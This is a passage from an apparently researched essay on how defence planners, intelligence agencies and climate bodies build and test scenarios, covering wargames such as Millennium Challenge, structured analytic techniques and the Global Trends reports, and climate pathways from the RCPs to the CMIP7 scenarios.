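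Adding more scenarios can make the services harder to control. Gunzinger observes that the four reviews after 1993 kept adding missions to the two wars, and that the services used the new missions to justify programmes they already had. Fitzsimmons takes an older example from the political scientist Arnold Kanter. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons, so his defence secretaries could reject a conventional programme simply because it did not fit his strategy. President Kennedy wanted a flexible response to many kinds of attack, so every service could claim that its favourite programme added flexibility. A wide set of scenarios reveals more weaknesses in a plan, but it also gives the plan's supporters more chances to show that it works. Officials can limit this by asking what each programme adds in a scenario compared with other uses of the same money.

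### What the Pentagon has done since 2018

The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations. In April 2021 it created an Analysis Working Group to oversee the quality of studies that go to its leaders, and in February 2022 it issued standards for them. Each study of a military campaign should include at least one case based on the common starting point, and the Pentagon expects other cases that depart from it. Studies must also offer several options, state their main assumptions, and test how the result changes if a new technology performs better or worse than expected. GAO now lists all its recommendations as implemented, but notes that the standards do not explicitly require anyone to keep the scenarios up to date. The GAO listing shows that the Pentagon has the right rules, but not yet that its leaders use the analysis.

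Political leaders made the next change. The Department of Defense's *2025 Interim National Defense Strategic Guidance* (2025) put a new force planning construct into effect immediately, but officials blacked out its contents in the released version. According to a Washington Post report on a leaked copy, carried by Stars and Stripes (2025), the Pentagon would put the defence of Taiwan and the American homeland first while "assuming risk" in Europe and elsewhere. It would measure its forces against a "sole pacing scenario", a Chinese attempt to seize Taiwan while the United States also defended its own territory. The Post also reported that some passages were nearly identical to text from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

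The Pentagon published its full strategy in January 2026. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that the strategy still allows for two wars but leaves the second to allies. If America is fighting China, for instance, Europe must hold off Russia. The public version contains no figures for the size of the forces. The 1993 planners published theirs along with their reasoning, so outsiders could check whether the forces matched the strategy.

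The plan depends on the allies being ready in time. The Reagan Foundation's *Simultaneity* calls this the right destination on the wrong timeline, and points out that an unexpected war in another region is already using up munitions that a war over Taiwan would need. Planning around a single scenario also reverses one of the reforms of 2002. The reformers thought that planning around just two wars, in Iraq and Korea, took too little account of uncertainty. A single scenario does make it easier for a defence secretary to turn programmes down.

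### Playing against an opponent

Planners decide what the enemy does in a planning scenario, but in a wargame the players acting as the enemy look for the weakest point in the plan.

The US Naval War College ran more than 300 games between the world wars, and Japan was the usual enemy in the larger campaigns. Student officers commanded the two sides and moved model ships across a floor that represented the sea, while umpires worked out the damage from tables of gunfire and armour. In early games the American fleet steamed straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines, and arrived weakened and thousands of miles from a dockyard. Players gradually adopted a slower advance, capturing islands to use as bases, and the Navy's real war plan changed in the same way during the 1930s.

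Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had studied at the college and led the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later said that the games had prepared the Navy for everything except the kamikaze attacks. He overstated their success, since Japan's long-range torpedoes also surprised the Navy in 1942. The Navy was also learning from exercises at sea in those years, so the games were only part of the reason for the better plan.

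Millennium Challenge, in the summer of 2002, was a far larger test. US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on the exercise, which combined computer simulation with live troops and involved more than 13,000 people. The American side, Blue, tested new ideas for fast, networked warfare against a country in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, Red. He sent orders by motorcycle so that Blue could not intercept them, then struck first with large numbers of missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank sixteen warships, including an aircraft carrier.

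The organisers restored the fleet and carried on. They then restricted Red, for example by ordering it to leave air defences where Blue could destroy them. Van Riper gave up his command during the exercise and complained that the organisers had scripted the result. The organisers answered that live troops were waiting and that they could not test their many other ideas if the war ended in its first days. Some defenders add that the simulation had put the ships unrealistically close to the shore.

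The restart was reasonable, because stopping would have wasted most of the exercise. The restrictions on Red were more damaging, because they meant Blue's eventual victory could not count as evidence that its ideas worked. Joint Forces Command admitted in its report that the limits on Red had ultimately scripted the outcome.

A single game can show that a failure is possible. The sinking of the fleet did that even if the ships were too close to the shore, because somebody then had to explain why it would not happen in a real war. But a single game gives very little evidence of how likely the failure is. If a plan fails one time in five, a single game will miss the failure 80 per cent of the time, while 24 independent games would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time.

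*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) describes 24 war games that the think tank CSIS ran on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham designed the games. Players chose the moves, and fixed rules based on past campaigns and weapons data settled the battles. The designers could therefore change an assumption, such as Japan's role in the war or whether a common American missile could hit ships at sea, and play again.

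In most of the games, the United States, Taiwan and Japan stopped the invasion. But in the standard version the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers, between ten and twenty other large warships and hundreds of aircraft, most of which were destroyed on the ground. Taiwan lost when it fought alone.

The pattern across the games is more useful than the share that China lost, which, as with the Colorado River simulations, is not a probability. For China to lose, Taiwan's army had to hold out, American aircraft had to be able to fly from Japan, and the United States needed plenty of long-range anti-ship missiles, the best of which it used up within about a week. A single game could not have separated these conditions from luck or one player's good decisions. But even a hundred games would not correct an error in the rules, because every game would repeat it.

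### Tests that officials used, and tests they overrode

Some of the best results came from cheap, early tests. War games at the Naval War College in the early 1920s suggested that aircraft did far more damage to a fleet if many attacked at once. Joseph Reeves, who had taught there, took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925 and pushed the Navy's only carrier, the Langley, to operate 42 aircraft instead of 14. The Navy therefore learned how to use a carrier before it finished building its first two large ones.

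In a narrower test for its 2019 budget, the Air Force examined how risk would change if it bought F-35 fighters at different rates. It found that it could lower the risk by keeping purchases steady instead of increasing them, and spending the savings on munitions. GAO describes this as a useful result on a fairly small matter. Service officials also said they rarely ran such tests unless senior leaders told them to, so a defence secretary may be able to get more of them by asking.

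The Marine Corps made a much larger change in 2020. Its commandant, General David Berger, cited wargames when he decided to give up all the Corps's tanks and most of its cannon artillery and invest in missiles and drones for a war in the Pacific. Several retired generals objected that the games had been too narrow and that the Corps would need its tanks elsewhere. Outsiders cannot easily judge the dispute because much of the analysis is secret.

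The Japanese navy overrode a result in May 1942, while rehearsing its attack on Midway. Mitsuo Fuchida, a naval airman whose memoirs historians do not entirely trust, wrote that an umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was in charge, reduced the number of hits so that only one carrier sank, then let it return for the next operation in the rehearsal. The fleet sailed later that month and lost four carriers in the battle.

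American officials had a clearer warning in 1964, when the Pentagon ran a series of war games on Vietnam called Sigma. In the games, bombing North Vietnam did not make it give up the war in the South, and the American side had to keep sending more forces. The players in the September game included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. The United States began its sustained bombing of North Vietnam in March 1965.

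## How intelligence agencies use alternative futures

Intelligence analysts use scenarios mainly to test their own judgements, because they do not choose policies. They have to work out what a foreign government is doing or about to do from incomplete evidence, some of which that government may have planted. Analysts who settle early on one explanation tend to fit the rest of the evidence to it.

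The best-known example is the American agencies' joint estimate on Iraq of October 2002, which they wrote in about three weeks. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the evidence fitted other explanations. For instance, the CIA thought the high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, but specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets. Analysts put the lack of firm evidence down to Iraq's skill at hiding things, so it could not count against their theory. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

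Congress responded in 2004 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies. The act told the director to make sure they carried out alternative analysis "as appropriate". Alternative analysis means deliberately questioning a judgement and exploring other explanations or outcomes. In 2007 the director's office made alternative analysis one of the standards for intelligence reports.

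Letting analysts disagree in print would not have been enough. The State Department's intelligence bureau had dissented from the nuclear judgement in the 2002 estimate on Iraq. In the version it published that month, the CIA reduced the argument over the aluminium tubes to a remark that some specialists believed they were for conventional weapons. Fishbein and Treverton (2004), writing for the CIA's centre for analytic training, urged analysts working on fast-moving threats such as terrorism to question their assumptions together and continually, not just in occasional exercises. That would require the agencies to change how they worked.

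### Techniques that use scenarios

The agencies call their methods structured analytic techniques, and the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) explains twelve of them. Five use scenarios or help analysts build them.

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down their main judgement, list everything that must be true for it to hold, and ask how sure they are of each item. The CIA's example is the sniper attacks that killed ten people around Washington in October 2002. Many people assumed that the sniper was a white man acting alone and driving a white van. The police arrested a black man and a black teenager in a blue car. A check would have shown how little evidence there was for ruling them out, though it would not have identified them.

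In what-if analysis, analysts assume that an event has already happened and work backwards to explain how. This lets them set aside the argument over whether it could happen. High-impact, low-probability analysis also concerns an event that few people expect, but it concentrates on why the event would matter, what might trigger it, and what officials could do to prevent it or limit the damage. Analysts can use either technique to warn a minister about a coup, for example, without claiming that one is likely.

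Alternative futures analysis is the intelligence version of scenario building, often done with a two-by-two matrix. It takes more time than the other techniques, so the CIA reserves it for situations that are too complex or uncertain for a single forecast. Another technique is to choose indicators, the intelligence term for signposts, and check them regularly.

### Telling rival futures apart

An indicator is useful only if analysts are much more likely to see it in one future than in the others. Pherson Associates (2012), a firm that trains analysts, defines the indicators of an event as observable conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together without that event.

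Suppose a country has moved troops to a neighbour's border. The troops may go home after an exercise, stay as a threat to win concessions, or invade. Analysts put the odds of these futures at 60, 30 and 10 per cent (invented numbers for illustration). They then list things they might see in the next two weeks and estimate how likely each would be in each future.

| Indicator | Exercise | Threat | Invasion | Chance of invasion if analysts see it |
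|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks move close to the border | 95% | 95% | 100% | 10% |
| State television attacks the neighbour every night | 50% | 95% | 70% | 11% |
| The army sends blood supplies to field hospitals | 5% | 20% | 80% | 47% |

To get the last column, the analysts multiply the starting odds of each future by the likelihood of the indicator in that future. For the blood supplies, the results are 0.03 for an exercise, 0.06 for a threat and 0.08 for an invasion. These add up to 0.17, and the invasion's share is 47 per cent.

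The tanks look alarming but are almost useless as evidence, because they would arrive in any of the three futures. The broadcasts raise the chance of a threat from 30 to 44 per cent but barely change the chance of an invasion. The blood supplies matter a great deal. If the army does not move any, the chance of an invasion falls to about 2 per cent.

A government that is only threatening to invade its neighbour may also send blood supplies to make the threat believable. If it would do so 70 per cent of the time, seeing the supplies raises the chance of an invasion to only 25 per cent. Analysts therefore look for indicators that are expensive or difficult to fake.

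Indicators are also little help to an analyst who has almost ruled out a future. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could hit Israel's air bases, so it took the Egyptian build-up that autumn for an exercise. It still rated war unlikely on 5 October, after the Soviet Union had begun flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Egypt and Syria attacked the next day. In the invented example, an analyst who starts with a 1 per cent chance of an invasion, and splits the rest two to one between exercise and threat, raises that to only 7 per cent after seeing the blood supplies. A key assumptions check is meant to catch the mistake earlier, when the analyst sets the 1 per cent.

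Agencies can also get warning from statistical models. *Estimating State Instability*, an article on the CIA's website, reports that three models of political instability had successful prediction rates of around 80 per cent. Because collapses are rare, most of the alarms from such a model can still be false. Suppose that 5 of 160 countries are about to collapse and that a model classifies 80 per cent of both the unstable and the stable countries correctly. It flags four of the five and 31 of the other 155, so only about one alarm in nine is right. Analysts still have to examine each flagged country, but that means 35 countries instead of 160.

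### Global Trends

The National Intelligence Council, which produces the American agencies' joint estimates, applied alternative futures to the whole world. From 1997 it published Global Trends about every four years, so that each new administration would have it while writing its national security strategy. The reports looked up to about twenty years ahead. According to Treverton, who chaired the council during President Obama's second term, secret information hardly helps beyond about a year, so the writers had to consult widely. They reached more than 2,000 people for the 2017 edition.

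The National Intelligence Council prepared its March 2021 *Global Trends* report, which looked ahead to 2040, by reviewing earlier editions and then talking to academics, Washington high school students, African civil society groups and Asian business leaders, among others. Contractors ran simulations and scenario exercises. The writers projected population, the environment, economies and technology, which they thought they could do with reasonable confidence. They then considered how people and governments might respond, which was much less certain, and turned the main uncertainties into scenarios.

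The National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* bases its five scenarios on three questions: how severe global problems become, how states and other groups deal with one another, and what states prioritize.

| Scenario | The world in 2040 |
|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | The United States leads a revival of democracy |
| A World Adrift | China is the leading state but does not dominate the world |
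| Competitive Coexistence | America and China both prosper and compete in a divided world |
| Separate Silos | Globalisation has collapsed, and countries have retreated into economic and security blocs |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | Environmental disasters set off revolutionary change from below |

The five scenarios differ more in the relationship between America and China than in technology. None depends on how capable AI becomes, although technology was named as one of the four forces shaping the period. A policy on advanced AI could therefore pass in all five without being tested under the conditions that matter most to it.

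### What the reports got right, and who used them

In one of the three scenarios in the National Intelligence Council's *Paradox of Progress* (2017), called Islands, slow growth and protectionism turn countries inward, and a pandemic in 2023 leads governments to restrict travel, which slows trade. Covid-19 arrived three years earlier. The match shows only limited foresight, because a pandemic within twenty years was fairly likely and earlier editions had warned of one. The scenario was more useful for its account of how governments would react and what it would cost, because an official could have tested a plan for medical supplies against it.

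The council had outside reviewers examine its first four reports and described their findings in the 2012 edition. The reports had the direction of change right, with China rising and Russia declining, but they tended to underestimate its speed, particularly that of China's rise. Planners who rely on scenarios with this error prepare for the right events too late, and the error is hard to notice because the scenarios look sound.

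There is much less evidence that policymakers used the reports. Gale (2021) notes in *The NIC's Global Trends 2040 Report* that the incoming intelligence director reviewed the 2021 edition before it went to President Biden and Congress, but this doesn't show that they used it. Treverton calls the series a brand that officials, scholars and business people look to, but he helped to make it. No decision is publicly linked to Global Trends in the way that Shell's refinery upgrades are linked to its scenarios. The council also told readers that the report did not represent the agencies' coordinated view. This gave the writers freedom to speculate, but it meant that no agency had to stand behind the report or act on it.

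### The end of the series

In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the team in the council that wrote Global Trends, and dropped the edition it had drafted for that year. This was part of a reorganisation that would cut her office, the ODNI, from nearly 2,000 staff in February to about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). In its *Fact Sheet* on the changes, the ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. It said the draft broke professional standards to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

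Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* gives another explanation from former officials, who told the New York Times that findings such as the threat of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's message supporting fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, who was one of the intended readers of Global Trends as President Biden's national security adviser, denied that it had ever pursued a political agenda.

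ODNI quotes nothing from the draft in its fact sheet, so outsiders cannot use it to judge the complaint about standards. Conflict with the president's priorities is weak evidence of bias, because governments commission long-range scenarios partly to find out where their priorities might be wrong. Wack's oil-shock scenarios also contradicted what Shell's managers believed. But he was writing for managers in private, while Global Trends was a public document that the president's opponents could quote.

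ODNI explained which offices would take over the work of several other centres it was shrinking, but it named none for long-range futures. It still publishes its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), but that deals mainly with the following year. Gabbard has since left, and in November 2026 the new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some dismissed employees to return, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). By early December there was no public sign of a new futures group.

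Think tanks only partly fill the gap. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), an Atlantic Council survey of 447 people, found that 63 per cent expected the world to be worse off in ten years. Planners can learn from such forecasts what experts expect, but they don't get a set of different futures in which to test a decision.

Britain still publishes its equivalent, *Global Strategic Trends*. The Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre, which the 2021 edition of *Global Trends* thanked as a partner, released the seventh edition in 2024, looking as far ahead as 2055. It has a more obvious customer than *Global Trends* had, because the ministry also buys ships and aircraft that will serve for decades. British and American analysts both use fixed phrases to express odds, but the same phrase can stand for different ranges. "Unlikely" means a chance of about 25 to 35 per cent to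 a British analyst and 20 to 45 per cent to an American.

### Whether the techniques help

American intelligence agencies adopted structured analytic techniques widely before anybody had tested them much. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), by Artner, Girven and Bruce, examined 63 intelligence reports. Six of 29 long CIA assessments clearly used the techniques, as did eight of 20 papers in a mixed sample from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two of 14 National Intelligence Council reports were built around them, and two more mentioned them in a box or an appendix. Almost all the analysts who spoke to the researchers said that many colleagues found the techniques too slow.

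The reports that did not use the techniques were often very good, but they generally assumed that current trends would continue. Those that did separated assumptions from judgements more clearly, gave clearer reasons, and were much better at considering alternatives. That last advantage is partly built in, because a report made of scenarios has to contain alternatives. The researchers, who call the study a pilot, knew which reports had used the techniques when they judged them, and they did not check whether any of the reports proved accurate.

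One CIA paper in the sample shows a sensible way to handle the dispute over whether to give odds. The analysts named one outcome as most likely for a foreign country, described two very different alternatives, and listed the shocks that could lead to them. A senior official could read only the most likely outcome. Artner and colleagues doubt that such officials have time to follow several futures that lead to no clear conclusion, and suggest that agencies write some scenario papers only for other analysts and working-level staff.

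The few experiments have mostly tested a different technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts draw a grid with rival explanations along the top and evidence down the side, mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. A 2004 Mitre Corporation experiment, which Artner and colleagues summarise, found that the technique reduced confirmation bias only among people with no background in intelligence. A study from 2000 found that structured hypothesis testing clearly improved accuracy in one experiment but did little in another.

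The most serious criticism of structured analytic techniques is in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018), where Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued that the techniques treat each bias as if it ran in only one direction. A method that corrects overconfidence can leave analysts underconfident, and agencies rarely check for this. In 2014, Mandel and Alan Barnes had examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them very good but too cautious, so training those analysts to doubt themselves more would have made their forecasts worse.

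They also objected that the techniques can add noise, meaning random inconsistency. A grid with five explanations and twenty pieces of evidence has 100 cells, and two analysts may fill them in differently, as may one analyst on different days. The finished grid looks rigorous even if nobody could reproduce it.

Later experiments support the critics. Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) trained half of a group of 50 intelligence analysts to use the grid, then gave all 50 a problem with a known answer. The untrained analysts were slightly more accurate. In a related paper, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel (2019) found that the trained analysts did not follow all the steps, so the grid may have failed partly because people find it hard to use. Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin (2020) compared the grid with a step-by-step method based on probability theory and found that neither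 improved accuracy.

Simple arithmetic worked much better in the 2018 experiment. If an analyst gives three explanations probabilities of 60, 40 and 20 per cent, and only one can be true, the figures must be wrong because they add up to 120. Scaling them down to total 100 gives 50, 33 and 17. Correcting the analysts' figures in a similar way and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61 per cent. An agency could do this without changing how its analysts reason, provided they were willing to write down numbers.

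These results do not settle whether scenarios or what-if papers are worthwhile, because the experiments tested a method for choosing between explanations of existing evidence. Tetlock had reported in 2005 that writing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate, but Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote the standard textbook on the techniques, reply that agencies use scenarios to describe futures that policymakers may face, not to predict. According to *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), a reader's summary of their book, the techniques are also meant to bring analysts' private thinking into the open, where colleagues can share it, build on it and criticise it. On this view, it is useful for an analyst to set out even a wrong assumption about aluminium tubes, because a colleague who knows about rockets can then object.

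This is a good argument, but the agencies do not always follow it. Most of the scenario papers in one of RAND's samples did not explain how the analysts had built the scenarios, and most lacked concrete indicators of which future was becoming more likely. An agency could also test the claim about visible reasoning by giving two groups of reviewers the same flawed assessment, attaching the analysts' assumptions and working to one group's copies, and seeing which group finds the flaw more often.

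## How climate bodies use scenarios

Climate researchers, unlike many intelligence analysts, have to explain how they build their scenarios, because other teams feed them into their own computer models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, has used shared scenarios since its first report in 1990. Central banks now use climate scenarios too.

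### From a social story to a damage estimate

A climate scenario starts with a story about society's future population, wealth and technology. Integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and land use together, turn the story into yearly emissions. Climate models turn the emissions into temperatures and rainfall. Impact models then estimate how the new climate affects crops, rivers or health, and economists may put a monetary value on those effects.

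The simplest version of the first step is a multiplication:

emissions = population × income per person × energy used per pound of income × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

The same society can have very different emissions, depending on how much carbon dioxide its energy produces. Suppose that by 2100 the population has grown by a quarter, income per person has doubled, and the economy uses 40 per cent less energy per pound of income. If each unit of energy also produces 20 per cent less carbon dioxide, emissions rise by 20 per cent (1.25 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.2). If the cut is 80 per cent, emissions fall by 70 per cent.

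Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide emitted, because the gas builds up in the air. Each extra 1,000 billion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. If emissions stay at 40 billion tonnes a year for the 75 years to 2100, they add 3,000 billion tonnes and about 1.35°C, on top of the roughly 1.4°C of warming since the nineteenth century. If they fall steadily to zero by 2070, they add 900 billion tonnes and about 0.4°C. The two policies differ by a little under 1°C, but because the climate's response is uncertain, the likely range for the first policy alone is 0.8 to 1.9°C. Researchers therefore need to run each scenario through many climate models.

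Those models represent clouds, oceans and forests differently. If each research centre also chose its own emissions, nobody could tell whether a Japanese model showed faster warming than a British one because of its clouds or its emissions. The centres therefore run the same scenarios in rounds of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). A hydrologist and a crop scientist who use the same scenario can also combine their results, because both assume the same future. The IPCC (2007) noted that most impact studies at the time of its 2001 report had considered changes in climate, but very few had also considered changes in society.

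Supercomputer time limits the number of scenarios. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) present the newest set, seven main scenarios they designed for CMIP's seventh round. They ask each centre to run a scenario at least five times if it can, from slightly different starting conditions, because chance alone can make one simulated decade wetter than another.

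In all seven scenarios, the economy grows as if climate change did no harm to farms, cities or workers. Van Vuuren and colleagues leave the harm out because impact researchers will add it later and would otherwise count it twice. They admit that their scenarios are plausible only under the assumption of no harm, and that this assumption matters most in the hottest ones.

### Four generations of scenarios

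The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) began with four stories in a two-by-two matrix. Societies put either economic growth or the environment first, and they either grew more alike or stayed regional. Modellers set population, economic and technological trends for each story, then used six models to produce 40 scenarios. None included new policies to limit climate change. *Box SPM-1* of the report describes its six illustrative scenarios as "equally sound".

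The IPCC writers also left out futures in which the world economy collapses. They reasoned that emissions might be low in such a world and that people would have more immediate problems than the climate. Leaving out these futures was sensible for a study of emissions, but it would be a poor choice for a ministry asking whether a poor country could still afford sea walls.

One lesson of the exercise was that a single story could lead to many feasible emission paths, according to the IPCC's *Working Group III*, which assesses ways to cut emissions. Researchers therefore separated stories from emission paths in the next set of scenarios, the four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) of 2011. Each pathway set greenhouse gas concentrations up to 2100 but left open what kind of society had produced them. The number in the name is the extra heating in 2100, so RCP8.5 means 8.5 watts per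 square metre of the Earth's surface. Climate modellers could start work at once while other teams wrote the social stories.

Those stories became the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which modellers published in full in 2017. They range from a sustainable world (SSP1) through regional rivalry (SSP3) to rapid growth on fossil fuels (SSP5). Researchers combine each society with a level of heating, so SSP5-8.5 is the fossil-fuelled society at the highest level. To reach a lower level, they add climate policy to the model and estimate its cost. The combinations serve as a large stress test of policy, and it is informative that some proved infeasible. For example, no model run held heating to 2.6 watts per square metre in SSP3.

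This round was slow. Modellers began producing the emissions data in 2015, and the climate centres finished their main runs around 2020, when several of the projected years had already passed. Studies of floods and harvests could start only after those runs.

| Set | What it fixed | What it left open | Highest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions scenarios, 2000 | Population, economy and technology, with no new climate policy | Which of many emission paths would follow | A1FI |
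| RCPs, 2011 | Greenhouse gases in the air | The society that emitted them | RCP8.5 |
| SSPs, 2017 | Five societies, crossed with levels of heating | The policies that link them | SSP5-8.5 |
| CMIP7 scenarios, 2026 | Mainly carbon dioxide emissions | How much of the gas stays in the air | High |

In the newest set of scenarios, most model runs take emissions as their input. Oceans and forests absorb part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and they may absorb a smaller share as the world warms. Earlier sets left out this uncertainty by fixing the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, so the new results may vary more even for the same emissions.

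| Scenario | What happens to emissions |
|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, after governments roll back climate policy |
| High-to-Low | Follow High until mid-century, then fall to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Medium | Follow the policies in force in 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | Follow Medium until 2040, then fall to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Low | Fall fast enough to make it likely that warming stays below 2°C |
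| Very Low | Fall as fast as plausible, bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 |
| Low-to-Negative | Fall later than in Very Low, then go below zero to undo a larger overshoot of 1.5°C |

Van Vuuren and colleagues dropped the old top scenario, SSP5-8.5, because they judge that emissions that high have become implausible now that renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have been lower. They expect their new top scenario, High, to warm the world by almost 3.5°C by 2100, while the IPCC's best estimate for SSP5-8.5 was 4.4°C. Even High would require people to burn more fossil fuel than companies can extract at today's prices with today's technology, and it might also require a shortage of materials to hold back cheap solar power.

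The low end of the range has also risen. Many of the old low scenarios assumed emissions cuts in the 2020s that did not happen, and even the lowest new scenario no longer stays below 1.5°C, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the IAMC, a consortium of modelling teams. The consortium warns that warming in the High scenario could still exceed 4°C if the climate is more sensitive than the central estimate, so a town would be wrong to drop 4°C from its tests because SSP5-8.5 has gone.

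### Whether scenarios should carry odds

In May 2001 Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, argued in *Nature* that the IPCC should have estimated how likely its new scenarios were. Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had led the report on the scenarios, and his co-author Arnulf Grübler replied two months later that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not guess which is most likely (Grübler and Nakicenovic 2001, *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*).

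Schneider's side argued that officials will assign odds anyway, and will do it worse than experts, who have techniques for controlling known biases. The 2000 report shows how easily this can happen. It contained 17 scenarios for the A1 story, a world of rapid growth and global convergence, and only six for A2, a divided world with a fast-growing population. An official who treats all 40 scenarios as equally likely gives A1 a 42.5 per cent chance and A2 a 15 per cent chance. One who treats the four stories as equally likely gives each 25 per cent, and the modellers did not intend either set of odds.

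Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) make a fuller case against odds in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They accept probabilities for physical quantities, such as how much the world warms if carbon dioxide doubles, because scientists can compare models with temperature records since 1856. They trust probabilities much less for population, technology and politics, where the twenty-first century may differ from the twentieth as much as the twentieth did from the nineteenth. They expect officials to believe the experts whose odds suit their values, and to mistake an abstract number for a fact about the world.

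Lempert and colleagues propose instead to start with a policy and ask how likely a bad future must be before another policy becomes better. This is robust decision making, the computer search for ways a policy could fail. One study they cite found that the best near-term cut in emissions depended mainly on the chance of very large damage and the chance of a highly variable climate, so officials could limit their debate to those two. Lempert and colleagues concede that analysts still choose the models and the ranges, and that ordinary probabilities are probably more useful when the science sets clear limits on the problem or there are few ways to hedge.

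The sides disagree most about emissions, because emissions depend on what governments decide. If the IPCC told ministers that a high-emission future had a 10 per cent chance, that figure would already include a guess about what the same ministers would do. Schneider's opponents are right that this makes it a strange guide for those ministers. But a town choosing a flood wall has almost no influence on world emissions and must treat them as given, so published odds would help it more than they would help a climate negotiator.

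The IPCC's scenario writers still do not assign probabilities to their scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues say recent attempts to calculate odds for emissions rest on judgements that most researchers in the field do not share. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect readers to consider High and Very Low less likely than the scenarios between them. Removing SSP5-8.5 was also a judgement about likelihood, but readers can learn from it only that the scenario fell below the cut-off.

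### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Researchers created RCP8.5 as a high-emissions case, but scientists and journalists widely described it as business as usual, according to *Science Brief 39* (2021) from PCIC, a Canadian climate research centre. The confusion is understandable because RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, but it also assumed that the world would burn about five times as much coal by 2100, which was more than a continuation of existing habits.

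In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in Nature that the "business as usual" label for RCP8.5 was misleading. They wrote that existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming by 2100 and that researchers should present RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case. The climatologist Michael Mann objected the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), contrasting their figure with the 3 to 5°C range usually cited from past IPCC projections. Gavin Schmidt, in *BAU wow wow* (2020) on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, was happy to drop the phrase, as the IPCC had already suggested, but thought this would change little of substance.

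Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy made the strongest defence of RCP8.5 that August. In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), they found that total carbon dioxide emissions to date were within 1 per cent of the RCP8.5 figure, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 matched fossil fuel emissions better. In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy answered that RCP8.5 agreed better with total emissions.

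Much of this dispute depends on the date. As a simplified example, suppose emissions are 40 billion tonnes a year in 2020 and either stay there or rise steadily to 100 billion by 2100. Cumulative emissions on the rising path are about 340 billion tonnes higher by 2050, which adds only 0.15°C, and 2,400 billion tonnes higher by 2100, which adds about 1.1°C. Agreement with RCP8.5 up to 2050 is therefore weak evidence that the world will follow it to 2100. An engineer designing a drain to last until 2050 makes only a small error by using RCP8.5, but an economist who uses it to estimate losses in 2100 under current policy could overestimate warming by more than a degree.

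Later events support Hausfather and Peters on the narrower question of what people should expect by the end of the century. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite them in calling the highest emissions implausible, and explain that the new High scenario is neither business as usual nor a no-policy baseline for the others. They also warn readers not to treat Medium as the most likely future. These warnings may not be enough. The 2000 report also said that none of its scenarios was business as usual, but the phrase returned within a few years, probably because planners want to know where the world is heading. Schneider had predicted that readers would assign their own probabilities if they were given none.

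### Stress tests for banks

A bank can lose money from climate change in two ways. Floods and heat can damage the homes and businesses it has financed (physical risk), and sudden government action can leave a coal company unable to repay its loans (transition risk). The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors founded in 2017, publishes scenarios that combine the two. The scenarios give its members a common starting point, according to the Bank of England's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario*.

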